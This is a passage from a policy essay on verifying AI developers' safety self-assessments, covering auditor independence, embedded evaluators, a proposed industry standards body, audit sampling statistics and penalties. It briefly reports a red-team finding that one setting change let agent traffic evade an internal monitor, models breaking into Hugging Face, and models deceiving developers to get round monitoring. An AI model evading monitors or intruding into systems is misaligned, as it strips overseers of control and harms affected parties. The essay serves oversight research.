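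What an auditor checks matters as much as who hires the auditor. Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether developers meet the duties in its law, such as publishing a framework and following it. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass that audit every year.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, sees outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal work. This is partly reasonable, since the developer's own staff know the model best and outsiders can bring skills they lack. But if the developer decides where it needs outside help, it also decides which of its claims nobody else examines. The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning that a badly designed audit scheme could miss the most consequential harms applies to this arrangement. Outside assessment can complement the developer's work only if outsiders can also ask questions the developer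 would rather avoid.

Brundage and colleagues agree that auditors should define their own criteria. They would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry, and require auditors to disclose their financial ties. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The best evidence that this would help comes from an experiment in India.

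### The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who reported their pollution to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of another system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

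Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, and found that its audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

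Under the new system, auditors falsely reported compliance about 80% less often, which would leave false reports at roughly 6% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

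The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. A regulator that copied the central fund but not the repeat measurements might see much less benefit. The result also depended on the regulator being able to act on what it learned.

A technician can check an emissions audit by measuring the same chimney again, but no instrument measures whether an AI model gives "meaningful uplift". Paying AI auditors for accuracy would work for claims that can be checked, such as "the filter ran on all traffic". For contested judgements, a bonus for agreeing with a second team would mostly reward auditors for guessing what that team will conclude.

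The other changes are easier to copy. A second team could repeat a random selection of each auditor's tests from the logs. Random assignment needs enough qualified organisations to draw from, but even with three, a developer could no longer count on getting the one it preferred. A regulator could fund the central pool with a levy on developers. At 0.1% of revenue, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law would pay $500,000 a year, and one with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million. Developers would still pay for the audits, as they should, but an auditor would not lose a client by reaching a conclusion the developer disliked.

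### Evaluators inside the company

Some of the most important claims are about what happens inside a developer's own systems, and nobody can test these claims through a programming interface. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how to check them through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have much the same access as employees who assess risk.

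METR carried out the first such test in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with access only to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

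The second assessment was less satisfactory. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. Being on site helped them ask OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The material was also so extensive that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

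For future assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose that:

- evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models behave as intended throughout their development and use;
- the developer give them any information they request or explain its refusal;
- the work continue all year, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes;
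- evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep control of its text;
- the developer redact only sensitive information, with the evaluators stating whether a redaction affects their conclusions;
- serious unresolved concerns go to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. These statements leave most of the terms open, so a developer could keep its promise while limiting evaluators to a narrow subject, a few weeks and a short summary.

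The exit clauses that the paper mentions as a way to reassure developers deserve particular suspicion, because they could allow a company to withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. If companies used such clauses, the published assessments would be mostly favourable, and readers would not know how many others had gone unpublished. At the very least, evaluators should be free to announce that an assessment took place and that the company ended it.

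Evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff may also come to share the staff's outlook or hope to work there. American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for a year after leaving the job, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor of the developer they assessed, mainly to protect trade secrets. To protect the evaluators' independence, the period would also have to cover jobs at the assessed developer.

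As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that hosts evaluators risks embarrassment and lawsuits that a more secretive company avoids. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The SAFE AI Act would remove this disadvantage by putting government evaluators inside every covered company, but the government would first have to recruit them.

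### A standards body founded by developers

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other large AI companies on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies modelled it on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. Later that month they were planning to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

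The comparison with brokers is incomplete. Their regulator is effective because most American brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overrule its decisions. A developer that disliked SAFA's findings could leave, unless customers, insurers or a future law gave it a reason to stay.

The plans cover support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and accreditation of auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

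Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers with no say in its standards. This fear is understandable, even if the founders' concern for safety is sincere, because the founders would help decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need an assessment.

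SAFA could do the most good or the most harm through accreditation. At present anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and a common standard would help buyers recognise a competent one. But if developers control the body that licenses auditors, an auditor who angers one developer could lose access to the whole market instead of a single client. The pool of experts is also small. The people being considered as scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If the same few people advise the developers' body, the government's institute and the independent evaluators, agreement among the three will provide less independent confirmation than it appears to.

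SAFA could still run a central pool like the one in Gujarat, collecting fees from its members and assigning auditors at random. Its founders could set this up without waiting for Congress. The arrangement would be more credible if someone other than the members repeated a sample of the audits.

### Other people who could report on a developer

People declare wages much more accurately than business profits, probably in part because employers also report wages to the tax authority. Several groups have information about AI developers that could provide a similar check on the developers' risk assessments.

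| Who could report | What they could confirm | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | How many chips a developer rented, and for how long | What the chips computed and what the resulting model can do |
| Outside evaluators | How a model performed in their tests | Models, results and systems that the developer did not show them |
| Customers | How a product works in use and what the seller promised | Unreleased models and the developer's internal tests |
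| Incident reporters, such as the victim of an attack | That harm occurred, when and how it reached them | What went wrong inside the company, and near misses |
| Employees | Which results a report left out, and whether managers put pressure on testers | Work in other teams, and much of what happens after release |

A compute provider is the closest equivalent to an employer who reports wages to the tax authority, because it already keeps exact records for billing. Suppose a developer declares that its training run stayed below 10^26 operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 69 million hours to reach 10^26. If the provider billed for 10 million chip-hours, the developer's claim is almost certainly right, provided it used no other supplier.

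A bill for 69 million hours would be harder to interpret. The total would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% of peak speed and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, so the bill alone wouldn't show whether a run had crossed the threshold. The developer might also have split the hours among several models. A checker could still use the report to decide where to ask for training logs. Such reports would be less useful for checking Google, which trains its models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself.

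Customers are more useful for checking a recruitment tool's exemption than for judging a frontier model. An employer knows whether its recruiters read the applications with red marks, what the sales representative promised and which settings it switched on. A national authority could ask a sample of employers for this information without warning the provider. But an employer that uses the tool to avoid reading CVs may prefer to say little, because it has its own duties to worry about.

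Incident reports are independent only if they come from outside the developer. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring. Usually only the developer could notice the deception, so a legal duty to report it would produce another self-assessment. A company whose servers an AI agent has broken into can report the attack without the developer's agreement. An authority that collects both kinds of report can look for attacks that victims reported but developers did not.

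Employees can see what is missing from a report. They may know that a test gave an alarming result before the team changed the prompts, or that the company never tested the version it released. Charnock and colleagues expect some of them to tell an evaluator working in the office things they have not raised with management. But such disclosures depend on individual courage, and an absence of complaints does not show that there was nothing to complain about. A checker could collect this information more routinely by asking the people who ran each test to confirm, separately from their managers, that the report describes the test correctly.

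Outside sources may also have reasons to stay quiet. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so they would lose money if a report delayed its models. An evaluator that needs the developer's approval for its text can't send the authority a fully independent report.

None of these people can report a capability that nobody has discovered. If the developer stopped testing too early, its employees and managers will sincerely believe the low score, the chip records will look normal, and customers may not try the dangerous task for months. Finding a hidden capability takes someone with access to the model, a large budget and permission to keep trying. Outsiders also can't see what a developer privately "expects", although Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on that word. An embedded evaluator could get some evidence of it from internal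 forecasts and messages.

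## Deciding how many self-assessments to check and which

An authority with capable, independent checkers still has to decide what they should check. Suppose developers publish 40 model reports a year, each with 25 claims that a checker could verify separately. That makes 1,000 claims, some of which take days to check. The authority wants to know what share of the claims are wrong, and to catch any developer that has rated a dangerous model as below the threshold.

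A random audit estimates the error rate for all 1,000 claims, but much of the work goes into checking claims that turn out to be fine. A targeted check focuses on claims that look doubtful or would do the most harm if wrong. It usually catches more errors for the same work, but the error rate among the checked claims doesn't describe the others. An authority that uses only targeted checks also has no way to learn that it is targeting the wrong claims.

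### ECHA's random checks and its quota

ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, uses both targeted and random checks. In 2012, it chose about 86% of the dossiers it checked for compliance because something about them caused concern, and the other 14% at random. ECHA expected the random checks to give an overall picture of compliance, avoid bias in the selection and reveal common faults that it could look for elsewhere. For the targeted checks, software filters the whole database for dossiers that seem likely to lack important data.

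By the end of 2013, ECHA had found that 122 of 175 randomly chosen dossiers (70%) needed more information, according to its *Progress Report 2013*. The share was 65% among the 1,173 dossiers it had chosen in other ways, mostly out of concern. The lower share doesn't show that the targeting failed, because randomly chosen dossiers got a full check, while many targeted checks covered only one or two hazards and so were likely to find less. The random sample shows that dossiers ECHA had no particular reason to suspect often needed more information too. The 65% alone couldn't have shown this, since ECHA had chosen most of those dossiers out of concern.

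The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the legal minimum for ECHA's checks from 5% to 20% of dossiers. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to meet it for substances of 100 tonnes or more a year, and has until the end of 2027 for smaller volumes. It has to give priority, "but not exclusively", to dossiers that meet certain criteria, so it can also pick some at random. The Commission cited evidence, including the German checks, that a significant number of dossiers probably broke the rules. It chose 20% because it thought ECHA had the resources to check that many, so the figure has no statistical basis.

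ECHA says it met the target. Between 2009 and 2023 it checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of the full registrations, according to JD Supra. These figures depend on what counts as a check. According to ECHA's *What does 5% mean?*, the agency met the old quota with 1,130 checks, but only 321 covered a whole dossier and the other 809 covered selected parts. That quota applied to about 19,800 dossiers, so fewer than 2% had received a full check.

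One check can also count for several dossiers if companies have registered a substance jointly. CIRS Group reports that 190 full checks covered more than 1,170 dossiers in 2025. An agency under pressure to meet a quota could therefore favour substances with many registrants, or do many shallow checks. A quota for AI model reports should specify how thorough a check must be to count.

### Why 20% of 40 reports is too few

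A 5% quota would mean checking 2 of the 40 model reports, and a 20% quota would mean checking 8. Suppose developers have wrongly rated two of the 40 models. If the checker draws *n* reports at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those two is 1 − (40 − *n*)(39 − *n*)/(40 × 39), where the fraction is the chance that it includes neither.

| Reports checked | Share of all reports | Chance of drawing at least one of the two | Chance of drawing both |
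|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 18 | 45% | 70% | 20% |
| 31 | 78% | 95% | 60% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ECHA's current quota, the checker would probably miss both models. It would have to check 31 reports to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, and at that point it could reasonably check the other nine too.

Regulators can check a larger share of entries when a register is small. Britain's chemicals regulator, HSE, reports that it has checked 51 of the 116 dossiers for new substances on its register (44%), and that 11 of those 51 needed more data. Checking the same share of 40 model reports, about 18, would still leave a 30% chance of missing both wrongly rated models.

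A better plan is to check some of the claims about every model. The European Commission and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) adopted a similar plan for chemicals. Under that plan, announced in the Commission's *Chemicals* (2019), ECHA would screen all registrations by 2027 and check at least 30% of substances in depth.

### How many claims to draw

Suppose 24% of the 1,000 claims are wrong. This figure, used here only for illustration, is the failure rate Oertel and colleagues found among chemical entries. If a checker draws *n* claims at random and the true share of wrong claims is *p*, the share of wrong claims in the sample will fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* about 95% of the time.

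For 60 claims, this margin is 10.8 percentage points. Because the 60 claims are a noticeable share of the 1,000 in the population, the margin shrinks slightly, to about 10 points. The audit would therefore usually give a result between 14% and 34%. That is precise enough to distinguish an error rate of 24% from one of 5% or 50%, but not to detect an improvement from 24% to 20%. Halving the margin would require checking about 200 claims.

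The checker could save time by drawing four reports and checking 15 claims in each, since it would learn only four sets of tests and contact fewer developers. But errors in the same report tend to have common causes, such as a careless team or a bad test environment. Statisticians measure this clustering with a correlation that is 0 if claims in the same report are no more alike than claims in different reports, and 1 if every report is entirely right or entirely wrong.

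With *m* claims from each report and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 15 claims and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.8. The margin of error grows by the square root of that, from 10.8 to about 21 points, so the 60 claims give only about as much precision as 16 independent ones. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because four reports are too few to estimate reliably how much reports differ.

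Spreading the checks over all 40 reports avoids this problem. The checker first verifies the determination in every report, which may take little work for a small model far below any threshold. The checker then picks two of the other 24 claims in each report at random, which brings the total to 120 claims.

Suppose the checker finds 2 wrong determinations and 20 errors among the 80 other claims sampled. That is a quarter of the sample, which suggests about 240 errors among all 960 other claims. Adding the 2 wrong determinations gives about 242 errors in 1,000 claims, or 24%. With a correlation of 0.2, the margin is about 8 points, because the sample includes claims from every report and differences between reports no longer add to the chance error.

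Each of the two wrong determinations counts only once in this calculation because the checker examined every determination but only one in twelve of the other claims. Pooling all 120 claims would ignore that difference and give an error rate of 22/120, or 18%.

### Combining both aims in one draw

A checker can also check suspicious claims at a higher rate and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as every claim has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose it marks 200 of the 1,000 claims as suspicious, perhaps because they rest on a comparison with an earlier model, depend on redacted evidence or report a result just below a threshold. It then draws 40 of these (one in five) and 20 of the remaining 800 (one in 40).

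The sample contains 24 errors among the suspicious claims and 3 among the others. Each error in the suspicious group represents five in the whole population, and each error in the other group represents 40. The estimated total is therefore 24 × 5 + 3 × 40 = 240 errors, or 24% of all claims. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 27 out of 60, or 45%.

The checker has caught 27 errors, about twice the 14 expected from a plain random draw of 60. But the estimate is less certain, because half of it depends on three errors found among 20 ordinary claims. The margin of error rises from about 10 points to about 13.

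The IRS has so far kept its random audits, about 15,000 a year, separate from its audits of returns that seem likely to yield unpaid tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one selection of returns could serve both purposes. Some of the researchers worked for the IRS, which gave the team anonymised records of its random audits from 2006 to 2014. The researchers treated these audits as the whole population of taxpayers and had several programs choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

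Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much tax each return understates. It sorts returns into groups with similar predictions, draws more often from riskier groups, and picks at random within each group. It then weights each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the example of the 200 suspicious claims.

| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Systematic error in the estimated average | Chance variation in that estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found little or nothing |
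|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted understatement only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, one of the best settings | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Choosing only the riskiest returns found the most unpaid tax but gave a biased estimate of the average understatement. Adaptive Bin Sampling found almost as much, with a difference within the margin of error. It removed nearly all the bias, but its estimates varied 1.7 times as much as those from a purely random sample. It also selected fewer honest taxpayers than random sampling did.

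Bias is worse than chance variation for an authority that wants to follow compliance over many years. Averaging several years of estimates partly cancels out chance errors, but it does not remove a bias that runs in the same direction every year. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. But in any single year, a biased estimate with little variation can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one with more variation.

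An AI authority can copy the weighting more easily than the predictions. The programs learned from hundreds of completed audits a year. Forty model reports would be too few to train software well, so people would have to decide which claims look suspicious. The programs also chose entirely at random for their first two years, because results arrived a year late and they had no data to learn from. A new AI authority will also start without results, so it should choose a large share of its checks at random at first, and can target more once it knows where errors turn up.

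### Correcting for errors that checkers miss

These calculations assume that a checker always recognises a wrong claim and never condemns a right one. In practice, two figures describe the quality of a check. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that it correctly marks as wrong. Its specificity is the share of right claims that it correctly marks as right. If an authority knows both, it can correct the observed error rate:

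true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the checkers mark 20% of claims as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of wrong claims is then (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%. If the checkers went through all 1,000 claims, they would find about 164 of the 273 wrong ones and miss the other 109. They would also mark about 36 of the 727 right ones as wrong.

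The correction also makes the result less certain. An observed rate of 20% in a sample of 60 claims has a margin of about 10 points. Dividing by 0.55 widens this to about 18 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 46%. An authority that publishes the corrected 27% with the original 10-point margin would make its audit look much more precise than it is.

The authority also has to find out how good its checks are. One way is to give checkers a mix of real reports and invented ones with known errors. If they find 18 of 30 planted errors, the estimated sensitivity is 0.6, but anything from about 0.41 to 0.77 is plausible. With the same observed rate of 20%, the corrected rate would be 42% if the sensitivity were 0.41 and 21% if it were 0.77. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because someone had to think of them first.

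Another way is to recheck a random selection of claims much more thoroughly, including claims that passed. In the German chemical checks, the first screening caught only about a third of the failures that further checks found. This suggests the screening's sensitivity was a third or less, because the further checks probably missed some failures too.

Because checks are imperfect, the authority can miss wrong ratings even if it checks all 40 models. If each check has a 60% chance of catching a wrong rating and misses are independent, the authority has an 84% chance of catching at least one of the two wrongly rated models but only a 36% chance of catching both. Once it has checked every model to some extent, it should put further effort into better checks of the most capable ones.

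The formula doesn't account for undetermined claims. If 12 of 60 claims are wrong and another 12 are undetermined, the observed error rate lies between 20% and 40%, and the authority should correct both ends of the range. Dropping the undetermined claims would reward developers for writing claims that nobody can check.

### Checking past offenders more often

Many firms obey environmental rules even though inspectors rarely visit and fines are small. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). In his model, an agency divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A firm in the lenient group moves to the strict one if it is caught breaking the rules, and a firm in the strict group has a chance of returning if it passes an inspection.

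*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the scheme in a laboratory with 114 students. Players in the lenient group had a 20% chance of being inspected each period and faced a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the strict group had a 50% chance and faced a fine of 300. In one version, complying cost 200 a period, and a player in the strict group who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group.

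Complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the strict group was 150, so a player who thought only about the current period would break the rules and save 50. But a player who complied had a 45% chance of moving back to the lenient group, where the expected fine was 10. That combines a 50% chance of being inspected with a 90% chance of returning after passing. If a player values each future period at 90% of the one before it, as the game implied, it is worth spending up to about 352 a period to comply in the strict group. If the chance of returning after a passed inspection falls to 10%, that limit drops to about 172, and a player whose compliance costs 200 should break the rules. The scheme therefore depends on offenders having a realistic chance of returning to the lenient group.

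The students responded in the predicted direction, but less sharply. With a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, a perfectly calculating player would always comply in the strict group and never in the lenient one. The students complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one. Cason and Gangadharan also cite two field studies consistent with Harrington's model. In one, American pulp and paper mills caught in a violation faced more frequent inspections for the next three to six months. In the other, inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly deterred later violations.

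The model is awkward to apply to AI because a firm with middling compliance costs follows the rules only while it is in the strict group. With the figures from the experiment, it would spend about 31% of its time there, so it would comply less than a third of the time. This approach can reduce total pollution with few inspections, but it is a poor way to prevent a single catastrophic release. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that an agency that wants full compliance gains nothing from dividing firms into two groups, because it would have to inspect the lenient group often enough to deter violations there anyway.

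Friesen also proposes a variant that needs fewer inspections. The agency moves firms into the strict group at random, doesn't inspect the lenient group at all, and lets firms leave the strict group only after they pass an inspection. This isn't feasible when the agency wants a very high rate of compliance or when complying is expensive. An AI authority could hardly leave a group of frontier models unchecked.

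Other economists have questioned the theory behind the scheme. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results assume that all firms are identical and that the agency knows what compliance costs them, and may not hold otherwise. An AI authority is unlikely to know what a developer saves by stopping its tests early. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offer another explanation for high compliance, which is that an agency may tolerate some violations in return for better behaviour elsewhere.

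An AI authority can still use developers' records to decide where to make extra checks, as long as a good record never exempts a developer from the basic ones. In the example of 40 reports, the authority could check the determination and two random claims in every report, but check ten random claims if the developer has a confirmed error. It could go back to checking two claims after, say, two reports in a row from that developer without errors.

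"Confirmed" is important here because checkers make mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims (a specificity of 0.95), a report whose ten sampled claims are all correct still has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10). Without a second opinion, an honest developer could stay under closer scrutiny for years. Cason and Gangadharan describe an extreme case in which habitual offenders go into a third group that no firm can leave. If inspectors sometimes condemn innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

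### A random audit of the EU register

Authorities need a different plan for the exemptions that providers register under Article 6(3) of the AI Act. There may be thousands of them, too many to check individually, but authorities can draw a sample from the register.

The sample size depends much more on the desired precision than on the size of the register. To estimate an error rate of about 24% to within 5 points, an authority would need to check about 246 entries from a register of 2,000 and about 276 from a register of 20,000. A 20% quota would require 400 checks for the smaller register and 4,000 for the larger. Checking 4,000 entries would catch more individual errors, but it would be far more than the authority needs to measure the error rate.

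National authorities should draw one sample for the whole EU and divide the work. If each of the 27 countries drew ten entries of its own, none would learn much about its own providers, and differences in method could make the results hard to combine. The draw could proceed as follows:

1. On a fixed date, the authorities save a copy of the register, so that later edits don't change who is in the sample.
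2. They sort the entries by the condition on which the provider relies, such as "narrow procedural task" or "preparatory task", and draw at random within each group. They can draw more heavily from a small group and correct for this by weighting.
3. They request the written assessment behind every selected entry. A provider that doesn't reply stays in the sample. Its classification is undetermined, and it may have broken its duty to keep the file.
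4. Two people check each file with the same list of questions.
5. From the entries that pass, the authorities draw a smaller random sample and test the products themselves, for instance with paired CVs and customers' usage logs.

Suppose they draw 250 entries, and the files show that 30 of the classifications are wrong. They then test 40 of the 220 products that passed and find 6 more errors, or 15%. That rate suggests about 33 hidden errors among all 220. The estimated total is 63 errors out of 250, or 25%, about twice the 12% found from the files alone. Because the estimate of hidden errors is based on only six cases, a true error rate anywhere from about 17% to 38% would fit the results.

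The law may make the last step harder than the others. A national authority has a duty to evaluate a system only when it has sufficient reason to suspect misclassification, and selecting an entry at random doesn't provide one. If the product's file gives no such reason either, the authority may have to rely on publicly available versions, customers' cooperation or the provider's consent. If many providers refuse, the second sample will no longer be random.

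A sample from the register also can't detect anyone who isn't in it. The missing providers include:

- those who rely on the exemption but never register;
- those who believe their product falls outside the listed areas, or isn't AI at all, and therefore see nothing to register;
- those whose systems were on the market before December 2027 and have not changed significantly since.

An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may not appear in the database either, although changing the chatbot's purpose in this way can make the employer a provider under the Act. Outside researchers would also miss the entries on law enforcement, migration and border control, which are in a part of the database that only authorities can see.

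Experience with chemicals suggests that the unregistered part of a market can be large. When inspectors across the EU checked imported substances, one in three substances in mixtures had no REACH registration, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). Even a perfect audit of registered dossiers would have missed these substances. The project was targeted, so the share among all imports may be lower.

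The inspectors found them because they started with products instead of dossiers. AI authorities could do the same by drawing a random sample of employers, asking which software they use to sort job applications, and looking up each product in the register. If a third of the products that should be registered are missing, the error rate calculated from the register describes only the other two thirds. Some employers will not know that their software contains AI, so the authorities should ask for product names and classify the products themselves.

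### Secrecy and gaming

An authority should publish its method for selecting claims to check, but draw the sample only after the developer has submitted its report and deposited its logs. A developer that knew in advance that its cyber tests would be checked could take more care over those than over its biological tests, and the sample would then understate the overall error rate. If the logs are too sensitive to hand over, the developer can instead deposit a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that will no longer match the file if anyone edits it.

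The draw can be public. If it uses random numbers that nobody knew at the deadline, such as the results of a later state lottery, developers can confirm that the checker didn't single them out. This also prevents the checker from quietly choosing easy claims.

It is harder to decide how much to publish about the criteria for targeted checks. ECHA publishes the faults it often finds and runs webinars on how to correct them, which makes sense because it wants companies to fill real gaps. But if providers learn that an authority searches the EU register for the word "ranking", they may write "organising" instead. The authority can publish the faults it is looking for and keep its search terms secret. Random checks will show whether the search still works. If errors become more common among the entries it doesn't flag, providers have probably learned to avoid the search terms.

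A developer can also make its key claims less likely to be checked by adding other claims to its report. Suppose 5 of its 25 claims support the determination and the checker draws two at random. The chance of drawing at least one of the five is 37%. If the developer adds 25 harmless statements, the chance falls to 19%. The checker should therefore draw only from claims that bear on risk.

Even with a fair draw, a developer may decide that a false claim is worth the risk. If the checker draws two of the 24 claims other than the determination, the chance of drawing a particular one is about 8%. If the check has a sensitivity of 0.6, the chance of discovering that the claim is false is 5%, rising to 23% if the developer repeats it in five reports. Checking two claims per report can measure how often developers are wrong, but it will deter deliberate misstatements only if developers stand to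 lose far more from discovery than they gain from the misstatement.

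## Correcting and penalising wrong self-assessments

When a check shows that a developer has understated a risk, correcting the mistake is urgent because people may already be using the model. A fine comes later and mainly influences the next self-assessment. But companies don't always correct their mistakes. In the chemical industry, many have failed to supply missing data even after a formal request.

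### What happened after ECHA's requests

In 2024, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) finished checking companies' replies to its requests for more data on 241 substances, according to JD Supra. Companies had supplied the requested data in about 170 of these cases (roughly 70%). ECHA referred the other 70 or so to national authorities.

ECHA has to refer these cases because it can't fine anyone. REACH leaves penalties to the member states, so a company's chances of facing an order, a fine or a sales ban depend partly on where it is based. ECHA has said it will follow up, but the figures do not show how many of the referred companies later delivered the data or paid a penalty. A company that ignores a request keeps its registration unless a national authority acts.

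At present, a company can lose its registration over an incomplete dossier, but not simply because ECHA found the data inadequate. In its 2020 Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, the European Commission said it would make it possible to revoke a registration if the dossier breaks the rules. This requires an amendment to REACH, which the Commission had still not proposed by the end of 2025.

An AI authority could avoid this gap by deciding in advance that, if a developer misses the deadline, it will treat the model as above the capability threshold until the developer replies. This would give the developer a reason to hurry. The deadline can also be much shorter than in chemicals regulation, because a developer can often repeat a cyber test within days, while a long-term animal study takes years.

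### Whether AI developers act on outside findings

Outside evaluators of AI models usually have no right to an answer from developers. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues examined what companies did about evaluators' findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that indicated a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

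The researchers classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. They could document some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the findings, because the study counted a response only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding. If an evaluator privately warned a developer about a weakness and the developer fixed it without announcing it, the study would record no response. The same goes for a developer that announced a new filter but didn't credit the evaluator. Developers have some good reasons for keeping quiet, since describing a fix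 can show attackers what to try next.

The true share of unrepaired problems could therefore be far below 86%. It is a problem in itself that outsiders can't distinguish a company that repairs its mistakes in private from one that does nothing. Comparing the 86% with ECHA's 30% would also be misleading, because ECHA sends a legally binding request and checks the reply, whereas most of the AI findings were only published.

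Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up. A simple version would require the developer to answer every significant finding within, for example, 30 days, by fixing the problem, disputing the finding or explaining why it accepts the risk. The developer could report a sensitive fix confidentially to the authority, which would publish only that a fix exists and whether anyone has tested it.

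### What the laws allow

The table shows the maximum fines for a wrong self-assessment under the European, Californian and New York laws.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
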